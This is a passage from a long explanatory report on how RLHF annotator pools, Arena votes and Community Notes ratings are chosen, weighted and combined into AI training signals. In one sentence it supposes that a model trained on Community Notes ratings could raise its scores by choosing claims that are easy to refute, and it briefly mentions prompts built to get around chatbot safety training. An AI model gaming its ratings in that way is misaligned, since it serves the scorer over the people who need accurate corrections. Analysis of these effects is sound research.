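Even then, the sample would describe only committed users, because participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Sixty-one percent were men, and only four people were 65 or older. Activity still varied widely, with an average of 461 conversations and a standard deviation of 531, so the 300 participants amount to about 129 effective voters.

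## Documents on RLHF annotator pools and how their answers are combined

Companies that train chatbots with RLHF can know exactly whose preferences they collect, because they or their vendors hire the annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of such a group. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.

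### Who was in the early pools

Only 19 of the contractors answered a survey about their background. Ten identified as Southeast Asian and six as White. By nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are rough because more than half of the pool didn't answer and each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

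Other early pools were different. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the people who compared summaries for OpenAI were more likely to be White and American. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that every annotator for a DeepMind chatbot lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language, and that 81 percent were White. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that Anthropic used only workers in the United States for the model that preceded Claude, and that 68 percent of them were White and over 70 percent had a degree. Companies that used much the same method consulted Filipinos, Americans or Britons, depending on where they hired.

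OpenAssistant's volunteer pool was less balanced. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which more than 13,500 people wrote and ranked chatbot answers. Of the 270 who answered a survey on the project's Discord channel, 89 percent were male, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active users contributed much of the data, and the website encouraged them with points and daily leaderboards. In these respects, OpenAssistant is more like Midjourney's ranking prize than a hired pool.

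Hired annotators don't always contribute equally. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, and reports that 5 of the 56 contractors provided around half of the data. The pool was therefore statistically equivalent to at most 18 people contributing equally. On a question that divides people evenly, an estimate from 18 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

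### What companies have disclosed since

Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families from five companies and found that most of the information about annotators dates from 2022 and 2023. Anthropic's document for Claude 4, released in May 2025, mentions data platforms that hire and manage workers, who choose between outputs and test the model for weaknesses. It doesn't give their number, nationality or education. OpenAI's document for GPT-5, from August 2025, has no comparable information. Neither company explains whether it still uses human judgements to train these models, or how.

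Secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now write more about new abilities than about feedback, and that they have replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback. Meta, for instance, said in 2024 that models had generated most of the data it used to train Llama 3 after the initial stage. When an AI model judges the outputs, there may be no annotator pool to describe.

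The remaining human work has also become more specialised. A single comparison for WebGPT already took about ten minutes, and most of the contractors had degrees. Data companies such as Surge AI and Mercor have since recruited doctors, lawyers and scientists to write and grade answers. There is good reason to give experts' judgement more weight when an answer is either right or wrong. But the same experts may also be judging tone, humour or politics, where relying on professionals just narrows the range of people whose preferences count. The documents that Chalkidis surveyed contain no figures on how much preference data comes from experts, so the size of this shift is unknown.

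### How a company sets the weights

#### Agreement with the developer

OpenAI screened annotator applicants for InstructGPT by asking them to flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared their results with its researchers' own. It looked for agreement of about 75 percent or more on both tasks. It also graded applicants' responses to delicate prompts and asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

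Testing applicants for agreement with the researchers can substantially change the mix of tastes in an annotator pool. Suppose 60 percent of applicants share the researchers' taste and 40 percent have a different one. If 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second pass, the first group makes up 75 percent of the pool. This may be harmless if the test mostly catches careless work, but researchers can't tell from agreement alone whether an applicant was careless or carefully chose a different answer.

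OpenAI partly checked whether its screening test had produced an unusually uniform group of contractors by hiring a second group from the same companies without the test. The second group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened contractors did, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often, in 77 percent of comparisons rather than 73 percent. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have made the group unusually uniform. But both groups came from the same labour market, and people with different views on controversial topics could still prefer InstructGPT to a much worse model.

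Anthropic chose the workers who had been "most prolific", according to Chalkidis, rather than selecting them by agreement. Workers therefore had to be active to get a vote, whereas active people on a website gain influence unintentionally.

#### Written guidelines

Annotators are supposed to follow instructions rather than vote for whatever they like. Kilcher and colleagues told volunteers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and not to rank answers by personal beliefs. OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model was therefore also aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

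The instructions given to annotators can reverse which answer they prefer. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to do the opposite. The same person could therefore favor an answer that helped a user do something harmful when labeling training data, then reject it in the evaluation.

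Guidelines for annotators can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with simple answers, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. A Midjourney user who upscales a picture follows no such instructions, so the choice reveals more about personal taste but less about accuracy or safety.

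#### How much each person contributes

A company that wants to weight annotators equally can give each the same amount of work or correct for unequal amounts afterwards. As far as its account shows, OpenAI did neither for WebGPT, and it paid contractors by the hour. For InstructGPT, it limited each customer to 200 prompts, which stopped a few heavy users from determining what the contractors judged. But those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees, so people connected to the company had an early advantage in influencing which prompts were judged.

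Technical decisions also changed how much each ranking counted. A contractor who ranked four answers produced six comparisons, and one who ranked nine produced 36. OpenAI averaged the comparisons within each ranking, so both rankings counted equally. It did this because the reward model otherwise overfitted, learning quirks of the data instead of general patterns. Usually only one contractor ranked a given set of answers.

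The strength of a preference can matter too. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic discarded comparisons where the worker's preference was the weakest possible, and counted all others equally. For Llama 2, Meta kept all four levels of preference that annotators could express, and trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the preference was stronger.

Some of these systems were also trained directly on online votes. Anthropic first trained its reward models on data that included votes from Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, then on its workers' comparisons. Meta combined Stack Exchange data with its annotators' judgements for Llama 2. Very active forum users may therefore have influenced chatbots that companies present as the product of hired annotators.

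### Why one reward model gives a Borda count

Companies usually combine annotators' judgements by using the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a single reward to each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this method ranks answers by Borda count if annotators disagree and compare every pair equally often.

The idea of the proof is fairly simple. Write p(a, c) for the share of annotators who prefer a to c, and r for the fitted rewards. Leaving aside a small technical penalty on large rewards, the best fit satisfies

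Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

for every answer a, where both sums run over all the other answers c, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry chance of winning with a reward advantage of x. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets, which is its Borda score. If a had a higher Borda score than b but no higher reward, the model would predict no more wins for a than for b. The equation would then fail for at least one of them. So the answer with more wins must have the higher reward.

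In the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five voters rank blue first, but red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Solving the equation gives red a reward 0.31 above blue's and blue a reward 1.24 above green's.

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first colour | Share predicted by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
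| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets each colour's total right. Red's two percentages, for example, add up to 140 in both columns. But the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. A single reward per colour can't match all three results, so the fit gets nearer to red's unanimous win over green by reversing the close result between red and blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from voters with these preferences and used standard RLHF to train the model to name a favourite colour. It answered "red" almost every time. When they repeated the experiment without green as an option, it answered "blue". When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, the model favoured one colour, apparently by chance. The voters were simulated and never made a mistake, so the experiment confirms the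 theorem but doesn't measure how often real annotators produce such reversals.

#### Strong feelings and tactical votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* shows that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning the share of other answers that an annotator likes less, averaged over all annotators. An annotator who strongly prefers the top answer therefore counts no more than one who barely prefers it.

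One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that advises students on college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. If they are 80 percent of the users and always choose the answer that omits the grants, that answer wins by 80 to 20, even if the omission costs the other students thousands of dollars. Comparisons from consistent annotators contain no information about this loss, and the paper proves that no method can always recover average utility from such data.

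Inconsistent annotators can help here. If the richer students find the grant only slightly annoying, with a reward difference of 0.2, they choose the answer without it 55 percent of the time. If the poorer students have a reward difference of 5 in the other direction, they choose the answer with the grant 99 percent of the time. The answer with the grant then wins 56 percent of all comparisons. As with curation, the result depends on whether people who care less also choose less consistently.

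Borda also rewards dishonesty. If two of the three people who rank blue first pretend to like red least, red's score falls from 7 to 5 and blue wins with 6. Hired annotators have little reason to do this, since they seldom know how the others voted or care which answer wins, but volunteers who want to change a model's politics might do it.

#### RLHF and curation with the same voters

In the A, B, C example, the compromise, C, does much better under RLHF than under curation. If both groups value C at 4 and everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 54.5 percent of its comparisons, C 54.3 percent and B 41.2 percent.

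The fitted rewards of A and C are almost equal. If the original model produces all three outputs equally often and β is 0.1, the new model produces about 51 percent A, 48 percent C and 1 percent B. This value of β matches ten rounds of curation with a shared taste. Under keep-or-discard or picks from a large pool, C would eventually disappear. If both groups value C at 7, C makes up over 98 percent of the outputs after RLHF. B, the minority's favourite, does badly in both versions because most people rank it last and RLHF doesn't reserve a share of the outputs for group 2.

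### The result depends on which pairs people see

The theorem requires every pair to appear equally often, but companies rarely arrange this. In the colour example, red and blue tie if annotators see them together exactly twice as often as they see either one with green. If the red-blue pair appears more often than that, blue comes first and the majority gets its favourite, even though the annotators' preferences and the training method haven't changed.

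In practice, the model largely determines which answers are compared. OpenAI's contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers from earlier versions of InstructGPT, so answers the model rarely produced rarely appeared in comparisons. Every pair within a ranking counted equally, as the theorem requires, but across many rankings, common kinds of answer were compared with each other far more often than rare kinds were. The Borda count therefore describes RLHF well when the set of options is fixed, but only approximately for a chatbot that can write almost anything.

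### Other ways of counting

OpenAssistant is unusual because its developers explicitly chose a voting rule. Several volunteers ranked the same answers, and Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a method from the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman. The method sorts the pairwise results by strength and accepts them one at a time, skipping any that would create a cycle. With the five colour voters, it first accepts red's 5–0 win over green and then blue's 3–2 wins over red and green. The final order is blue, red, green, so the Condorcet winner comes first. A reward model trained on this order would receive no information that two voters preferred red.

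*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes reward models that keep track of disagreement by giving each answer a range of possible scores. The researchers tested them on Anthropic's published comparisons, which mix judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their range, one of the new models did so 13 percent of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. Ranking by the low end gives objectors something close to a veto, which makes sense for dangerous instructions but could also suppress an answer that a minority only finds distasteful.

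Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which random pairwise contests can approximate. They trained Gemma 2 with a method that compares the model's answers directly with each other instead of giving each a separate reward. The model answered "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time.

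In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compared methods of combining annotators' answers by their worst-case loss. They measured this as the average utility people could get from the best possible model divided by the average they get from the trained one, in the population where this ratio is largest. The method behind maximal lotteries has the smallest worst-case ratio possible with comparisons alone. The ratio for standard RLHF can be about twice as large, even without a penalty for straying from the original model. With that penalty, it can have no upper limit, depending on which pairs people compare. These results suggest that a company should choose its pairs as carefully as its annotators, but they describe the least favourable population and don't show that RLHF usually serves people badly.

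### Choosing the electorate on purpose

Some researchers have tried to recruit people who better represent the public. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and scored the competing answers from 1 to 100. Each person could have at most six conversations, so no one could dominate the data as WebGPT's five busiest contractors did. The dataset also links every rating to a survey of the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues found that people in different places ranked the models differently, so the choice of participants can change which model appears best.

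Recruiting a wider range of annotators doesn't help much if the answers they choose among express nearly the same values, because their choices then reveal little about whether their own values differ. For Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta released in 2025, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The people varied far more than the models did. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately varied answers, and then collected almost 200,000 comparisons in the five countries.

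In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour instead of voting on its answers. The researchers turned the popular rules into a constitution, a written list of principles, which an AI model used to judge answers during training. According to Chalkidis, the resulting model showed less social bias and was more willing to engage with contentious topics than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The public helped choose the principles, but the researchers edited them and an AI model interpreted them. The comparison can't show whether the public would have approved of the individual answers.

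#### What a representative sample can miss

Matching a sample to the population on a few characteristics leaves others unbalanced. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), researchers recruited Americans through the survey platform Prolific and matched them to the adult population by gender, age and political party. Six percent of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19 percent in the census, and 31 percent were Protestant, compared with 46 percent of the public. Participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public, which could affect their views on how it should behave.

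Researchers can correct such gaps because they know who gave each answer. To raise the Hispanic share to 19 percent, they would count each Hispanic participant about 3.2 times and everyone else about 0.86 times. This would reduce the effective number of participants to 77 percent of the actual number. The correction assumes that the Hispanic people who joined the study think like those who didn't, which becomes harder to believe as the weights grow.

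Large research samples can also be young. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) had 1,095 participants, many more than InstructGPT's pool. About 44 percent were 30 or younger, and only 4 percent were over 60. Older people therefore have little weight in this sample, as they do among ChatGPT's users.

### Whose opinions the trained models reflect

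Another way to find out whose preferences count is to examine the finished model's answers. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from Pew's opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of different groups of Americans. Chalkidis reports that models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The views reflected by models without that training were closer to those of moderates with lower incomes.

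The change suggests that the later training altered the models' opinions, but it doesn't show that annotators passed on their own. Some of the tested models came from OpenAI, whose InstructGPT contractors included only three Americans among those who gave their nationality, though the contractors tended to have degrees. The guidelines, the screening and the researchers' example answers could all have moved the models in the same direction. Even contractors with no views on American politics could have had this effect by rewarding answers that sounded careful and polite, if that tone is more common in texts by educated liberals.

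Later audits found a similar lean on other questions. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT statements from two voting advice websites, and its answers were mostly environmentalist and left-libertarian. Chalkidis and Brandl found in 2024 that answers from Meta's Llama models were closer to liberal and pro-European positions than to conservative or Eurosceptic ones. Both studies tested the models on fixed political statements, whereas most users ask about other things.

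A 2025 audit by Huang and colleagues examined real conversations with Claude. According to Chalkidis, Claude mostly expressed values related to competence and service, while users expressed a wider range. This might mean that training had narrowed the model's values, or just that an assistant and the person it helps have different roles.

To separate these causes, a company could train copies of one model on judgements from different pools, using the same prompts and guidelines, then ask each copy the same opinion questions. If the copies gave similar answers, the guidelines or the original model would probably matter more than the annotators. Without such a test, a survey of the pool and an audit of the model can't establish that the annotators' opinions caused the model's answers.

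### Annotator pools and online curation compared

The contrast people often draw between deliberately chosen annotators and the web's accidental electorate fits recruitment better than it fits the counting rule. OpenAI selected its contractors with some care, but the Borda count followed from a standard formula for fitting rewards, and researchers proved the connection only later. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes the same point about RLHF in general, noting that designers can implement a voting rule while intending to remain neutral. The table describes typical cases, and some systems combine features of annotator pools and the web.

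| | Annotator pools | Online curation |
|---|---|---|
| Electorate | People whom a company or its contractor selects, sometimes only a few dozen | Anyone who uses the service and whose choices reach training |
| Ballot | A comparison or ranking under written guidelines | A click, upvote or upscaled image, for any reason |
| Weight | The amount of work each person does, unless the company limits or corrects it | Each person's activity, multiplied by the chance that a choice reaches training |
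| Counting rule | Close to Borda if all pairs appear equally often | Approval, Nash welfare or another rule, depending on the interface |
| Ability to correct | High, because the company can record who gave each answer and hire other people | Low for outsiders who download the data, higher for a platform that can limit active accounts |
| Accountability | A known company chose the people and wrote the guidelines, but may publish neither | Often nobody chose the electorate or the rule, and many voters don't know they voted |

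## Systems with open voting and a published counting rule

Annotator pools and online curation differ in both their voters and their counting rules, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. Two public systems make this easier to find out. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, visitors vote on chatbots' answers. On Community Notes, users of X vote on short corrections to other people's posts, and AI now writes many of these corrections. Both operators chose their counting rules deliberately, and they publish their code and at least some of the votes. Researchers can therefore apply a different rule to the same votes, or keep the rule and leave out some voters.

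### How Arena ranks chatbots

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena gives each chatbot a score by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, because ranking by share of wins would be unfair to chatbots that faced strong opponents. A chatbot that scores 100 points above another should beat it about 64 percent of the time.

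As in RLHF, this amounts to a Borda count if every pair is compared equally often. Arena shows new and leading models more often, but according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores.

Since 2024, Arena has also been able to correct for style. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold type, so the operators add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

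log-odds that A beats B = score(A) − score(B) + γ · (style of A − style of B).

The fit estimates γ, the effect of style, from all the votes. Suppose one chatbot writes longer answers than another and wins 60 percent of their contests. If that difference in length usually produces a 60 percent win rate by itself, the two chatbots get the same score, even though no votes have changed. The correction also discounts the votes of people who chose the longer answer because they wanted the extra detail.

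Much less is known about the voters. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes them as "a large community of model enthusiasts". The voters also write the prompts, so they decide which abilities are tested. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

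*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

Part of the advantage is luck. After 1,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. A company that tested 27 identical models and published the highest score would therefore overstate their quality by about 22 points on average. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

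Arena replied that the margins of error of those two scores overlap. They do, but this doesn't answer the objection that a company can choose to publish the luckier score. Arena had a better reply to the paper's simulations. The simulated gain was about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for twenty in another, but these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the error disappears as new votes arrive.

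If the versions really differ, new votes won't remove the whole advantage, because the company has found the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit of testing. Whether it helps other people depends on whether they share the voters' tastes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly available version to the site.

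The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8 percent, and put their share at 40.9 percent. The gap comes mostly from definitions, because Singh and colleagues' 8.9 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings it to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

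Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a model that was tested before release gets a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Arena also lists retired models publicly. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had largely disappeared from the contests, although only 47 were officially retired. Companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, which Singh and colleagues wanted to stop. The new rules deal with lucky scores but let companies choose the version that appeals most to Arena's voters.

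#### How the votes reach training

A company can use Arena's votes to choose which version of a model to release, just as GitHub used Copilot users' responses. Developers can also use the votes directly in training. Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve them, and it publishes part of its data. Singh and colleagues report that companies running their own models see every prompt sent to those models, while others could request only 20 percent of the data involving their models.

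Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps a model by training versions of one on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but did little for other tasks. This suggests that a model can learn what does well on Arena-style prompts without becoming much better at anything else. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how far the model would have risen on Arena itself.

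### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Arena's rule adds up preferences, while X's rule for Community Notes is meant to select notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. X described this approach, called bridging, in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name.

Volunteers propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings from the formula

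rating = μ + leniency of the rater + quality of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × viewpoint of the note).

- **Overall mean (μ):** how favourable ratings are in general.
- **Leniency:** how much more generous this rater is than others. A "helpful" from someone who approves of everything therefore counts for little.
- **Viewpoint:** a positive or negative number for each rater and each note. If the signs match, the formula predicts a higher rating, and if they differ, a lower one.
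- **Quality:** the approval that the other terms don't explain.

The program infers people's viewpoints from who tends to agree about which notes, without being given anyone's politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared these viewpoints with independent estimates in 13 countries and found that they matched the main political divide in each.

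Under its basic test, X shows a note if the note's quality is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

#### A note that loses with more approvals

Suppose 100 people rate two notes on the same post. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and the other twenty have −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the overall mean be 0.25 and everyone's leniency be zero.

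| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from the 80 raters at +1 | 76 (95%) | 56 (70%) |
| Approvals from the 20 raters at −1 | 2 (10%) | 14 (70%) |
| Total approvals | 78 | 70 |
| Viewpoint of the note | 0.425 | 0 |
| Quality of the note | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For note 1, the formula has to predict an average rating of 0.95 on one side and 0.10 on the other:

0.25 + quality + viewpoint = 0.95
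0.25 + quality − viewpoint = 0.10

Adding the two equations gives a quality of 0.275. Note 2 gets 0.45 because both sides approve of it equally often. Note 1 would have won under approval voting.

In this example, a note's quality is the plain average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.25. The size of each side has no effect. If 800 more people joined the larger side and voted as its members already do, note 1 would have 838 approvals and the same quality score. The rule therefore removes most of the advantage a side gets from being larger or more active. In practice, the effect of size cancels less exactly, because viewpoints vary by degree and the program penalises large values, which pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

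The Stanford textbook chapter on aggregation compares bridging to finding a Condorcet winner. The comparison is misleading here, since the larger side approves of note 1 more often and would probably give it a majority over note 2, while bridging is designed to let a minority block what the majority wants.

### AI writers and the people who rate them

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. AI writers can propose notes, but only human ratings determine which ones X shows. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X showed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human-written notes. AI notes received 304 ratings for each one X showed, including ratings on notes it didn't show, compared with 908 for human-written notes.

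AI writers choose which posts to write notes for, so they may have picked easier cases. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, about half said that the post didn't need a note, for example because it was a joke.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the Community Notes programme at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the daily number of notes rated helpful grew by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, the company's own AI system, Community Writer, wrote 52 percent of the notes rated helpful while using 22 percent of all ratings.

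#### Training on the ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using the ratings to train AI writers, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. X now does something similar. One of Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok, X's chatbot, further trained on Community Notes data. People rate the model's notes, and those ratings, which are counted by a published rule, can help train later versions. A model trained to get its notes shown has to write notes that both sides rate well, whereas one trained on Arena's votes can do well by matching the preferences of whoever votes most.

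Community Writer also filters notes before most people can rate them. In June, it drafted notes on 76,787 posts in its largest feed but submitted notes on only 8,981. After submission, another program estimates whether a note will succeed and can delete it after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it gives more influence to the first few raters, and to the earlier raters whose choices trained the filters, than to everyone else.

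The ratings may also teach a model to avoid difficult subjects. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to check, raters complained more often that the note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect or badly sourced. A model that learns from such ratings could get better ratings by choosing claims it can refute in one sentence.

### Too few active raters

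Most ratings on Community Notes come from a minority of very active people, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* shows that these people are more politically polarised than other raters. Its researchers reran X's published code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes that qualified to be shown when all raters were counted, 4,587 no longer qualified.

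That is a lot of influence for ten people, although 97 percent of the notes still passed. The researchers didn't compare this with removing the same number of ratings from ordinary users, so some of the notes may have failed just because they had fewer ratings. Strong political views are less of a problem under bridging than under a simple count, because a note needs support from people on both sides. But a few determined raters can still block a note by rejecting it.

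Truong and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. When about 12 percent of them consistently marked down good notes, the system stopped showing any good notes. Even with honest raters, it failed to show more than 40 percent of the good notes. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, it missed 1.3 percent. The two simulations differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a shortage of ratings does more harm than the formula.

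In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose a counting rule that gives more weight to people whose ratings, after the adjustment for viewpoint, agree with the estimated quality of notes. On widely rated notes, it matched the accuracy of the current method with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings.

However, the estimate of quality comes from other people's ratings, so a perceptive rater who often disagrees with everyone would lose influence. Volunteers on X already face a similar incentive. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final results, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may encourage them to vote for whatever they expect to win.

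### Slow decisions

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the successful notes in early 2025 were rated helpful more than 15 hours after the original post. Many people would have seen the post by then. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X began testing a new way of combining ratings in November 2025 after complaints about these delays.

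AI has made writing notes faster. When Community Writer and someone else both propose notes on a post, Community Writer is first 60 percent of the time. But R Street Institute found that the typical wait from writing to a decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding writers can't remove a delay caused by a lack of raters. In June 2026, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs before X will show it.

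### Correct notes that divide people

A true note can go unshown because one side dislikes it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X showed 6.9 percent of election-related notes around the 2024 American election, compared with 14.7 percent of all notes in the same period. It showed 39 percent of notes about scams and impersonation, which few people defend. They conclude that the system moderates divisive content too little "by design".

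People may write worse notes during elections, so these percentages alone don't prove that X hid good notes. Truong and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a study of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note. X never showed the note in 74 percent of those cases. The notes that do pass are usually reliable, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate.

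Better wording can get some divisive notes shown. In R Street Institute's data, X showed 15.8 percent of AI-written political notes and 5.7 percent of human-written ones, and raters less often called the AI notes argumentative or biased. This suggests that some corrections had not been shown because of their tone as well as their content, although the AI writers may also have chosen less divisive political posts. Wording can't help when one side rejects the fact being stated. X could lower the threshold for such notes, but it would then also show more notes that people approve of for partisan reasons.

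### When a group never votes

A new counting rule can give more weight to people who vote rarely. In the example above, bridging gave twenty people as much influence as eighty. If Arena knew who its voters were, it could give more weight to votes from underrepresented groups, as researchers do with survey samples, but this would not help a group that cast no votes.

Bridging can sometimes detect that a group is missing and withhold a note as a result. Suppose the twenty people at −1 have rated many other notes but not note 1. The program then has ratings from one side only, with 95 percent approval. Quality and viewpoint must add up to 0.70, but the ratings can't determine how to divide that total, so the split depends on the penalties. If the penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, quality comes out at about 0.12 and X doesn't show the note.

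But if those twenty people have never rated anything, the program has no evidence that their viewpoint exists. If the remaining eighty don't divide into other camps over note 1, and the overall mean stays at 0.25, the note's quality is 0.70. X would show it as having broad agreement, although most of the twenty would have rejected it.

Even people who vote may get no protection if they differ from others in a way the viewpoint term doesn't capture. Suppose one in ten raters on each political side is deaf, and they all reject a note because its only source is an audio clip without a transcript. If everyone else approves, the note has 90 percent support on both sides and passes easily. A model trained on these ratings would learn that such notes are good.

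X could add a second viewpoint term to pick up this disagreement if enough deaf people voted. If a group never votes, no formula can recover its preferences from the ratings. The operator would have to persuade some members of the group to vote, or ask them directly what they think.

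## Moral arguments about weighting people by their activity

Suppose a developer finds that a tenth of an image generator's users made most of the choices in a dataset. The developer could count every choice equally or every user equally, and could also ask people who never use the generator. The developer can't tell which of these is fair from data about who clicks.

### People with more at stake take part more

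The best argument for counting every choice equally is that people do more when they care more. An ordinary majority vote ignores how much people care, so 51 percent who barely prefer one option can defeat 49 percent who badly want the other. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) proves that this problem disappears in large elections if voting is voluntary and takes some effort.

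In their model, people choose between A and B by majority. Each person has a value v, which is how much they gain if their side wins, and a cost of voting c. They vote only because their vote might decide the result, so they take part if

c < v × (chance that the vote is decisive).

If costs range evenly from 0 to 1, a person's chance of voting is proportional to v. Let λ be the share of people who prefer A, and let v_A and v_B be the average values on the two sides. Then

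(votes for A) / (votes for B) = (λ · v_A) / ((1 − λ) · v_B) × d_A / d_B,

where d_A and d_B are the chances that one more vote for A or for B is decisive.

The first fraction on the right compares the two sides' total benefits. The second is above 1 if A expects fewer votes, because an extra vote for the losing side is more likely to make or break a tie. Suppose A had the larger total benefit but expected fewer votes. Both fractions would be above 1, so A would have to expect more votes, which is a contradiction. The side with the larger total benefit therefore expects more votes.

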